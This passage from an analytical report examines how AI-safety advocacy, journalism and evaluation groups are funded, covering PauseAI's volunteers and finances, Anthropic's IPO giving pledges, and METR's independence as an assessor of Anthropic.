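The accounts show $26.7 million in grants for 2025, almost four times the total on the institute's own list. The institute says the list is partial and that it made many other grants through separate calls for proposals. Some of the rest may have gone to related bodies, as in 2022.

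Research now has a smaller place in the institute's plans. The institute has paused its PhD fellowship in AI safety while it reconsiders the programme, and is not taking applications in autumn 2026. It does not accept unsolicited requests. Its only open programme is the Digital Media Accelerator, to which people with a popular channel can apply at any time.

### Tarbell and funded journalism

In 2024 the institute gave $150,000 to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that places early-career reporters in newsrooms, makes grants to established journalists and publishes Transformer, a news site about AI. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, and Longview Philanthropy has also given to Tarbell. Many newsrooms can't afford an AI specialist, so a free reporter appeals to editors for the same reason that a free Horizon fellow appeals to a senator.

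Tarbell's main safeguard is that newsrooms keep editorial control of the work it pays for, and its donors have no say in it. Another safeguard is disclosure. When Transformer wrote about where Anthropic's staff might give their money, it disclosed its funding from Coefficient Giving and a donation from one of the people it quoted. It disclosed Longview's donation only in an update, so this safeguard depends on editors remembering every relevant donor.

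Tarbell also refuses corporate contributions from organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI, and does not "currently" accept personal donations from their employees. Those employees may soon have billions of dollars to give away, so the policy could cost Tarbell a great deal. It keeps Tarbell from owing anything to the companies it covers, but several of Tarbell's donors want those companies regulated, and the policy does not address that conflict of interest.

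Critics of the AI safety movement, including Nirit Weiss-Blatt, regard Tarbell as part of the same donor network. Their strongest argument is about which subjects get covered. The institute's grant paid specifically for reporting on "current & future harms from AI", so a journalist with a good story about the technology's benefits would have had to find money elsewhere. Even if each article is accurate and fairly edited, readers may see more stories about danger than they otherwise would. Tarbell's defenders can reply that the grant also pays for reporting on lobbying and the inner workings of powerful companies, which journalists should investigate whoever is paying, and that the industry has far more money to publicise AI's benefits.

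There is some evidence that Tarbell's own outlet, Transformer, will criticise its donors' allies. *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* attacks political groups on the safety side for hiding donors behind a 501(c)(4), and compares them unfavourably with Leading the Future, the industry-backed fund that names its contributors. An investigation arguing that the risk of losing control of AI is exaggerated would be a harder test, because it would challenge the reason many of Tarbell's donors fund journalism.

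## PauseAI: volunteers, protest and the search for funders

PauseAI spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, about a tenth of what the Future of Life Institute spent on marketing in 2025. It wants governments to agree a treaty that would pause the development of more powerful general-purpose AI, and it relies on volunteers to build public support for one. It is among the existential-risk organisations that most resemble the disarmament campaigns of the Cold War, though it is far smaller than they were.

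### Two organisations with one name

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 on the chat service Discord, and a handful of people came to its first protest that May. PauseAI says it has been a registered foundation since February 2024. A loose leadership group of around twenty people ran it until December 2025, when a small paid team took over. Maxime Fournes, the chief executive, worked in deep learning for about ten years and then volunteered full time for two, mostly building the French chapter. Meindertsma now sits on the board.

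PauseAI's own leaders, da Rui and Fournes, give the fullest description of the organisation in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a fundraising appeal from mid-2026. They report more than 15 national groups, thousands of supporters and about 200 volunteer applications a month. The French chapter has more than a hundred paying members and its own payroll. National chapters are becoming separate legal bodies that raise their own money.

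PauseAI US is a separate 501(c)(3) charity with three employees, led by Holly Elmore. It campaigns for a global treaty and for US federal and state laws. The international organisation says that PauseAI US has different leaders and a different approach, but readers of the fundraising appeal doubted that the public would notice. One complained that the appeal left out how closely the two groups had worked together at the start. The two PauseAI groups share only a name, unlike the projects inside Effective Ventures, but each can still damage the other's reputation with donors.

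### What volunteers do

Volunteers spend much of their time trying to show politicians that voters care about AI. At a PauseAI conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, agreed with the organisers but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes think many politicians are in this position, and that better briefings won't get them to act unless constituents start writing to them too.

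PauseAI's first campaign across several countries involved twelve chapters and produced thousands of emails to representatives. In a later campaign about jobs, French volunteers sent an estimated 1,000 or more emails, collected over seventy testimonies and held simultaneous demonstrations in three cities. German volunteers have briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. Other volunteers hand out leaflets, run stalls and meetings, post on social media and help new local groups start.

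The work can be slow and discouraging. One Australian volunteer spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician, then had a bad first meeting with an aide who said no constituent had ever raised AI. The Australian chapter now shares sample emails and sends an experienced volunteer to first meetings. PauseAI has also introduced a tool that lets a supporter send a personalised email in under a minute. This will increase the number of emails, but each may have less influence. Da Rui and Fournes argue that politicians take such messages seriously because they take time to write.

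Few volunteers do much work between events. In mid-2026 the British chapter had about 20 people who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who reliably turned up when asked, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. At three hours each, those 20 would contribute 60 hours a month, less than half of one full-time job. PauseAI US asks its local leaders for much more time, five to ten unpaid hours a week, as well as some knowledge of AI governance, according to its advertisement *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders*.

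### The surge of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone. The news was already full of reports of AI agents breaking into companies. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days. The group's director, Joseph Miller, recalled that only two people had attended its first protest, outside Google DeepMind in 2023.

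| Protest | Organiser | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| London, 2023 | PauseAI UK | 2 |
| London, February 2026 | PauseAI and groups concerned with present-day harms | about 300 |
| San Francisco, 17 September 2026 | Stop the AI Race | about two dozen |
| London, 21 November 2026 | PauseAI UK | about 1,000, or "hundreds" |
| London, 5 December 2026 | Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug UK | hundreds |

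*Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) gives the higher figure for 21 November, and Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* gives the lower one. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, even 1,000 people would be at most 5% of those who signed up. The small San Francisco rally covered in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) took place at the height of the surge, though on a Thursday morning when most people were at work.

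Research on earlier movements suggests why so few sign-ups turn into marchers. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied people who had applied to join Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. All of them believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely than those who withdrew to know other participants and to have organised before. Strength of conviction differed little between the two groups. Someone who joined PauseAI alone after reading the news has neither advantage. But there are now so many new supporters that even a small share becoming active would matter. If 1% of 20,000 new supporters became reliable volunteers, the British chapter would have 300 instead of 100.

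The attention also brought in larger campaign groups. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners for a protest on 20 October, including the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United, but not PauseAI US. The walkout reached OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. According to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), activists there also wanted Congress to regulate AI more thoughtfully. These groups have their own members and donors, so people worried about AI may no longer turn first to PauseAI. The groups also have other reasons to oppose AI companies, and may be satisfied by laws that do little about extinction.

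### Where the money comes from

PauseAI raises money from donations, grants and merchandise, and spends some of it on stipends for volunteers. According to PauseAI, €175 a month can enable someone with a few spare hours at weekends to lead a chapter. It appealed for €21,000, barely enough to pay one junior employee, to support at least ten such people through 2026.

In mid-2026 the international organisation had enough money to last until October. Its leaders said it could survive on $300,000 a year, carry out its growth plan on about $1 million, and pay for advertising and more regional organisers on about $3.5 million. Even the lowest budget was higher than its previous average spending of about $200,000 a year, because it now had an executive team to pay. With $1 million it would also hire a fundraiser so that it was "never again one grant away from closing", which suggests that PauseAI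 had come to depend on a single grant despite its thousands of supporters.

The British chapter was in a similar position. It cost about £100,000 a year, all paid by the international organisation, which could keep paying only until the end of June. One reader of *One year of PauseAI UK* asked whether the chapter therefore had a month to raise £25,000. It was still organising marches in November, so it must have found money or managed with less.

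The surge does not seem to have ended the shortage. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) wrote in late November that grassroots groups were very underfunded, both as 501(c)(3) and as 501(c)(4) organisations, and that money would be most useful within weeks. Vael Gates founded one such group, Humans in Control, and most of the groups in the roundup described themselves, so it is partly an appeal. But the main AI safety funders could easily afford PauseAI's $1 million growth plan, which would take only about 0.05% of what they expected to give in 2026.

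### Does Coefficient Giving protect Anthropic?

Holly Elmore has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of not funding PauseAI US "because they serve Anthropic's interests", as Transformer reported. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, but these personal ties alone don't prove why Coefficient Giving made a particular decision.

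Grants to other critics of the industry count against Elmore's explanation. Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, gave $10 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to shut down frontier AI development everywhere, including at Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, also wants to restrict AI, according to Manifund. Both donors evidently tolerate the demand for a halt. However, Moskovitz made his gift directly, so it is weaker evidence of how Coefficient Giving's staff choose grants.

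A dislike of controversy would explain the refusal just as well. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna stopped funding several areas in 2024 because they wanted fewer things to answer for, and a group that pickets AI companies would give them more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund will not recommend work it expects to inflame public debate. A large grant from Coefficient Giving to a confrontational critic of Anthropic would be good evidence against Elmore's explanation. Her case would be much stronger if Coefficient Giving funded equally confrontational critics of every company except Anthropic.

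Funders have explained their doubts about advocacy most clearly when turning down groups other than PauseAI. Open Philanthropy told one Washington organisation that it set an especially high bar for 501(c)(4) groups, because they are politically sensitive and gifts to them get worse tax treatment. It also doubted the organisation's political skill. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund thought political advocacy was generally unpromising, and another worried that advocates would blur the danger of extinction with ordinary complaints about unreliable software. Funders may well have similar doubts about PauseAI, but that is an inference from how they treated a different organisation.

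The tax argument is weaker for PauseAI US, since donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3). Under the fixed spending test, such a charity can spend only a quarter of its lobbying allowance on urging the public to contact legislators. But the limits apply to money, so an unpaid volunteer who writes to Congress doesn't use up any of the allowance. A volunteer group can therefore legally do more lobbying than a charity that pays people to do it.

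*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that by October 2026 donors were also putting a lot of money into election campaigns. A general reluctance to fund politics therefore can't explain why protest groups remain poor. Donors may prefer elections because a political committee can buy advertisements immediately and everyone learns on election night whether its candidate won. A protest group takes longer to build, and its effect is hard to measure.

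### Doubts about a mass movement

Some of the objections come from people who would like a pause. One potential donor to the international organisation pointed out that companies develop frontier AI mainly in the United States and China, where the organisation does not operate, and guessed that persuading American officials was three times as likely to lead to a treaty as persuading Australian ones. Supporters answered that allied governments can put pressure on both powers, and that an Australian volunteer can't approach Congress. Their answer is a good reason for an Australian to volunteer, but it gives a donor who can fund work in either the United States or Australia little reason to choose Australia.

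Another commenter noted that the US government had banned Anthropic's Fable model in 2026 without any visible public campaign. Fournes conceded that politicians sometimes act without public pressure, but replied that another administration can undo an overnight decision just as quickly. The point about durability seems right, though a donor who expects superintelligence within a few years may care more about speed.

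Others fear that AI companies would capture a mass movement and steer it towards rules that protect them from competitors. They cite the Interstate Commerce Commission, an American regulator that critics say came to serve the railways it was meant to control. But an industry can also capture a regulator that experts and officials designed in private, so the risk applies to regulation in general. PauseAI's leaders think a precise demand is harder to capture than general anger, which is one reason they ask for a pause and little else.

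In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks that people in AI safety exaggerate the danger of involving the public, as if the public were "a kind of wild and crazy god". Some institutions that large donors support have also moved closer to PauseAI's position. In November, 80,000 Hours, which Coefficient Giving funds, published *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026), which argues that large majorities already worry about AI but don't yet treat it as a priority, and that the public could have more influence than the AI companies. If donors are happy to fund that message, they probably object more to PauseAI's protests or leaders than to its appeals to the public.

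Elmore's style puts off some possible supporters. On social media she criticises by name people who work at AI companies or cooperate with them, and she has said that her posts represent the outlook PauseAI US wants to convey. One person she has criticised, who works in AI policy, listed posts he considered cruel. He said he would never give to PauseAI US while Elmore was associated with it, or to the international organisation while it kept the same name and failed to describe accurately how closely the two were once linked. Alvaro Cuba, PauseAI US's development director, replied that people who join AI companies otherwise hear mostly praise. Another reader liked much of Elmore's writing, and was drawn to PauseAI US partly because it seemed unlikely to receive much Anthropic money soon, but was unsure whether to donate.

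### ControlAI and Stop AI

ControlAI makes similar arguments about extinction but depends mainly on professional staff who brief legislators. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Fournes says ControlAI's budget is at least ten times PauseAI's. The two organisations work together in Germany, and both attended a recent event at the Bundestag. Professionals can prepare for every meeting and follow up for months, which few volunteers with jobs can do. But a legislator may discount a paid lobbyist and listen to a volunteer who lives in the constituency.

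Activists in the San Francisco Bay Area formed Stop AI in 2024. The group wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and uses civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest, partly because they hoped to argue their case before a jury. These protests need only a few committed people and can attract a lot of press coverage for very little money. But they require far more commitment from each person than sending an email, and they leave members with legal costs and possibly criminal records.

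PauseAI keeps its protests legal and tries to make them look mainstream. Its leaders think that more radical activists can widen the range of ideas people are willing to discuss, but they refuse to work with anyone they expect to encourage violence.

### How volunteer groups screen and discipline people

PauseAI applies its main controls after people join, because a protest movement has to let almost everyone in. MATS, by contrast, rejects about 95% of its applicants before paying anyone. Every PauseAI member signs a code of conduct, and every chapter adopts the same public positions. Chapters pass important press requests to the central communications director. The central organisation can bar a chapter from using the PauseAI name, and is arranging to control the web domains and social media accounts that chapters depend on. It promises to publicly dissociate itself from anyone who advocates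 violence.

These controls work better on chapters than on individuals. A volunteer group has no pay to withhold, so it can only take away a member's tasks and access, or exclude them. In November 2025 Stop AI expelled one of its co-founders. The group said that he had assaulted another member in a dispute over access to its funds, and that his statements made it fear he might get a weapon and attack employees of AI companies. It told the police. OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside its offices temporarily after learning of a possible threat.

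By its own account, Stop AI acted quickly once it saw the danger, even though that meant reporting a founder. Expelling him protected the group's money and made its rule on nonviolence clear, but gave it no further control over what he did. Recruiting through friends may help, because friends can notice when someone is becoming desperate. But a close group may also wait too long to report one of its own, particularly if it believes everyone's life is at stake.

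Keeping the message consistent is a more common problem. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI. A supporter who attended the London march in February reported that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction. The supporter also disputed the organisers' claim that the meeting afterwards had persuaded people worried about present-day harms to support a pause. As the supporter remembered it, the organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march, and nobody seemed to change their mind.

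### Whether radicals help moderates

Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a radical group changes how people treat moderates in the same movement. Herbert Haines introduced the term and found such an effect in civil rights funding. Later studies have tested the effect on public opinion.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants, who read about moderate and radical groups in the animal rights and climate movements. Support for the moderate group rose when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. A group with extreme aims but ordinary tactics did not have this effect.

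Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group that the protest had not reached, so other news may have contributed.

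Radical tactics can also harm the movements that use them. In six experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020), extreme protest reduced support for the movement behind it. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns against governments between 1900 and 2006 and found that armed groups fighting for the same cause did not help those campaigns. Fewer people took part when such groups were active. Violence therefore seems much riskier for a movement than blocking a road.

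None of these studies concerned AI, where the contrast that helped Friends of the Earth may be harder to create. Most British adults had heard of Friends of the Earth before the motorway protest. Few people could tell PauseAI, PauseAI US, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race apart, so anger at one may spread to all. If the effect does occur, PauseAI may benefit little, because its protests could make ControlAI or a think tank look moderate, and those organisations would then get the meetings and grants. A donor who thought protest useful would have to fund it deliberately, since the protesters can't charge the groups they help.

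### What volunteers can replace

Volunteers give PauseAI freedom to criticise. PauseAI US tells people it is wrong to work at Anthropic, which a charity hoping for gifts from Anthropic's staff could hardly do. No funder can order volunteers to stop writing to their representatives, and a local group can keep meeting after a grant ends.

But the movement still needs paid staff to train volunteers, answer newcomers and keep chapters organised, and their salaries have made it more dependent on donors. Even before the surge in September, newcomers were arriving faster than the international organisation could absorb them, and it will lose many of them if it can't pay someone to reply.

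Regular small gifts could make PauseAI less dependent on large donors. About 830 people giving £10 a month, or roughly 4% of 20,000 sign-ups, would cover the British chapter's £100,000 a year. Members support the Union of Concerned Scientists, a much larger organisation, though it has had decades to recruit them. Paying members would expect some say in PauseAI's campaign. If half of them cared more about jobs or data centres than about extinction, PauseAI would have to decide how far to change the campaign to keep them.

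## Money from AI companies and their staff, and the groups that assess them

PauseAI US can expect few gifts from the Anthropic employees who became rich on paper when the company went public in November 2026. Most other organisations working on existential risk will have to decide whether to take such money. The decision is hardest for groups that assess AI companies, because they would be assessing the companies their donors' wealth depends on.

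### From funding a laboratory to owning part of one

At first the money went from philanthropy to the companies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected the main benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the research it would fund. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

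The board seat gave Open Philanthropy a say at OpenAI but little lasting power. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had also worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Resource dependence theory explains this well, because by 2023 OpenAI needed its employees' skills and Microsoft's money and computing power, while no charitable donor supplied anything OpenAI could not replace.

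The Amodeis and several colleagues had left OpenAI by then to found Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn led its first large investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz was another early investor, so two of the largest donors to AI safety owned part of a frontier AI company. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. The nonprofit now gains instead of the couple if Anthropic's shares rise, and outsiders cannot tell which causes it will support.

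### What Anthropic's founders, staff and board have promised

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes several promises to give shares away. The figures below value all the promised shares at the offer price. The share counts for employees and the company's match come from dividing TechCrunch's dollar estimates by the share price it used.

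| Source | Shares, millions | Value at $83, $ billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Co-founders' pledges | 1,350 | 112 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 847 | 70 |
| Company match for employees' gifts | 560 | 46 |
| Employees' pledges | 240 | 20 |
| **Total** | **about 3,000** | **about 249** |

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has pledged 80% of their personal stake. This is the largest promise but also the weakest, because Anthropic's filing for the listing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled when they will give or to whom. They also would not have to give up control of the company. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that a special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. A founder who gives away 98% of their shares can still help decide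 how to cast those votes, although a separate trust can appoint most of the board. An organisation that takes a founder's gift may therefore be taking money from someone who still runs Anthropic.

About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each share pledged by a longer-serving employee, and one for each share pledged by a newer employee. At the higher rate, a gift of $1 million in shares becomes $4 million. Other shareholders bear the cost of the match. Weinberg's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* describes this cost as a surprise in the figures that Anthropic showed to prospective investors. Anthropic also works with companies that run donor-advised funds, which are not legally required to pay out a minimum each year.

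The Public Benefit Fund started with 5% of Anthropic's shares. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline, so the next addition could come at a share price of about $124.50. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the fund is a wholly owned business entity, not a 501(c)(3), so that it can switch between different kinds of giving. Anthropic rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. It says the fund might, for example, make large gifts to traditional nonprofits or direct payments to particular populations, perhaps workers who lose out because of AI. Anthropic keeps its AI safety research inside the company. The fund could therefore give away tens of billions of dollars without much of it reaching organisations that work on existential risk.

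Hardly any of these shares can move before spring 2027. Underwriters usually ask insiders not to sell straight after a listing, because heavy selling would push the price down. Most of Anthropic's holders must wait up to 180 days, until 17 May 2027, unless first-quarter results release them sooner. Many employees also cannot give away most of their shares before then. The founders must hold most of theirs for up to a year. Meanwhile, Anthropic has made cash commitments that include $200 million to study and address AI's effect on jobs and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area. It has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a political group that wants safeguards on AI.

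### How much might reach charities

Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. Pollard calls the estimate "napkin math". The amount actually given depends on share prices, whether donors keep their promises, and how fast they spend.

In October 2025 OpenAI valued its foundation's stake in the company at about $130 billion. Adding the $249 billion promised at Anthropic gives $379 billion, so donating $37 billion a year would mean giving away almost a tenth of the total annually. American law requires private foundations to spend only about 5% of their assets each year. At that rate, the $379 billion would produce about $19 billion a year.

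Historians and advisers disagree about how fast people newly rich from AI will give. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", but he thinks the sense of danger and promise around AI should make these donors feel more urgency. David Callahan, editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy. He still expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually, partly because they will have more than they could sensibly leave to their children.

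If AI safety received just 5% of Ransohoff's figure of $37 billion a year, it would get $1.85 billion, as much as all its main funders together expected to give in 2026. But many other charities want the money. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing to grow, and this year it secured investment to supply recipients with more mobile phones. Coefficient Giving is trying to ensure that AI safety has organisations that can use its share, partly by paying founders to start new ones through Project Tailwind.

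The OpenAI Foundation is an example of how slowly promised money can turn into grants. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. Its first round of grants, announced that December, gave $40.5 million to 208 American community groups, equal to less than 0.2% of the commitment. Manifund expects it to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, which would equal 1%. The foundation also has a more direct conflict of interest than an employee who donates, because it appoints OpenAI's board and owns about a quarter of the company. An assessor of OpenAI that took the foundation's money would be judging its funder's main asset.

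### Testing the conflict of interest on METR

The usual argument is that organisations that assess AI companies need money, the companies' employees have a great deal of it, and both groups come from one social circle and want many of the same things, so assessors may soften their criticism even if no donor ever asks them to. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, is a good case for checking each part of this argument because it has closer access to Anthropic than almost any outsider.

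In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked for about $5 million for each main line of work in 2026. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that its growth depends on hiring excellent researchers and engineers, and that the pay at AI companies makes this harder. METR therefore competes for staff with the companies it assesses, and their success raises its costs.

Anthropic's employees could easily pay those costs. Karnofsky, who now works there and led the latest revision of its safety policy, has acknowledged that staff "could be a major source of donations" for possible outside reviewers, according to Transformer. The policy requires reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likewise states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, but an evaluator could meet that condition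 and still depend on donations from people who hold equity.

METR has dealt with this by refusing more and more of the money. Barnes once described a rule under which METR would take gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and people it worked with directly on major decisions about risk, and that in practice it was usually stricter. It now accepts no donations made "by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". METR has found enough money elsewhere to do this, and its supporters include the Audacious Project (run by the conference organisation TED), people from the trading firm Jane Street, and the Pew and Packard foundations.

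The rule still allows METR some indirect support linked to AI companies. METR receives grants on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donors are Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz, both early investors in Anthropic. The published rule mentions employees but not former employees, who may keep valuable shares for years. AI companies also let METR run their models without charge, which METR calls "significant free tokens". This support matters less than a large gift from an Anthropic executive would, and METR discloses the free tokens, but replacing the tokens would be expensive for an organisation that tests AI models.

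METR's social ties to AI companies are much closer than its financial ones. It has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts people from those companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, partly because of these ties. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR might have to if it followed the same rules. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports similar attacks on evaluators with close ties to effective altruism. METR does have the social ties that Gyges describes, and refusing donations does not remove them.

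### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's published work is the best evidence on whether it softens its criticism. In May 2026, METR judged that an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of people using its models. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

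METR then worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment for the work.

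METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main evidence was an index combining many tests of ability, on which scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Using models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic had tuned its models less closely to the tests than others had. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

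In August Anthropic publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic thought it plausible that the factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

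METR published both documents on 5 November, thirteen days before Anthropic priced its shares. They told investors that the company's public report had understated something important, which an assessor anxious to please Anthropic would have avoided. The finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast is weaker evidence of independence, because it may attract investors even though it alarms people who fear losing control of AI. What METR did does not fit the simple argument that shared friends and ambitions keep assessors quiet, though nobody can know whether a team without friends at Anthropic would have been harsher.

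METR depends on Anthropic for information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public material and took out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is a plausible reason. METR had negotiated the right to say when material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

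Anthropic can also end the arrangement. The company compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but the law requires banks to admit their supervisors, whereas METR has no such right. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff to be a real check, and two and a half people is few for a company of 5,300. Anthropic's need for a credible assessor gives METR some protection. The company has signed an accord with the White House in which AI companies promised to work with independent evaluators, and dismissing METR after a critical report would look bad. But that protection may weaken as Anthropic brings in more evaluators. It already works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with Hugging Face. A legal right of access for assessors would protect METR's independence more than a stricter donation policy could.

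### What other organisations accept

Epoch AI has taken a different approach from METR. Most of its money comes from grants and donations, but its *Support us* page states that it also receives funding from, and has contracts with, organisations that include large AI companies such as Google. Epoch AI argues that working with them helps the public understand where AI is going. OpenAI, for example, paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of advanced mathematics, and had access to many of the problems. The contract stopped Epoch AI from revealing OpenAI's role until December 2024, when OpenAI was announcing a model's high score on the test. Epoch AI later admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. Paid work can be useful and honest, but users of a test need to know who commissioned it and who has seen the questions.

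The Astralis Foundation refuses industry money. This also protects the organisations it funds, including METR, because its grants contain none of that money. Tarbell has a similar rule.

When Transformer checked in March 2026, the Center for AI Safety (a research and advocacy group in San Francisco), FAR AI and MIRI had published no policies on gifts from employees of frontier companies. The lack of a published policy is weak evidence of how they behave. MIRI campaigns against what the companies do, and the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" in a statement on 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares. A published rule is still useful because donors and readers can check whether an organisation has followed it, and because it is easier to refuse a friend's gift when the rule already exists.

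Coefficient Giving has promised to donate shares from its AI and biosecurity investments, and the Against Malaria Foundation will receive them. Without that promise, owning part of a safety company would give Coefficient Giving a financial reason to favour the company's products. The foundation is a sensible recipient because it has no say in AI policy. However, Coefficient Giving already gives the foundation large grants, and might be able to give less from its other funds if the shares rise in value.

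### Critics and defenders of the money

The most sweeping critics think better policies would not be enough. Williams argues that effective altruists are too close to AI companies and too willing to let AI take over the future, and that humanists should lead the opposition instead. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, warns in an essay for AI Frontiers, which also published Williams, that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with happy AIs. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, describes Anthropic as "basically an EA organization" and expects its IPO to send billions of dollars to a movement Torres considers harmful.

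These criticisms concern what the donors believe, so a conflict-of-interest policy cannot address them. The critics may also overstate how much the donors agree. One of Anthropic's co-founders is about to give to Trump Accounts, the US government's savings scheme for children, which is not a typical choice for an effective altruist.

In its statement, the Center for AI Safety makes a narrower accusation, that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organisers also point out that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed the statement, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. If the accusation is right, an organisation that accepts money from Anthropic's staff makes the company look more responsible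 than it is. Hendrycks has himself advised an AI company, Elon Musk's xAI, for a salary of one dollar a year. That tie does not refute the statement, but readers who discount METR's work because of its friendships should take the tie into account too.

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier AI companies. Leaving would be expensive for many of them, because employees normally lose any shares they have not yet earned. The charities they support could also lose the company's matching donations. The most important effect of the donation programme may be that it gives employees a reason to stay. An employee with doubts about Anthropic can reason that staying another year will save lives, which could well be true if they give to a charity that provides malaria nets.

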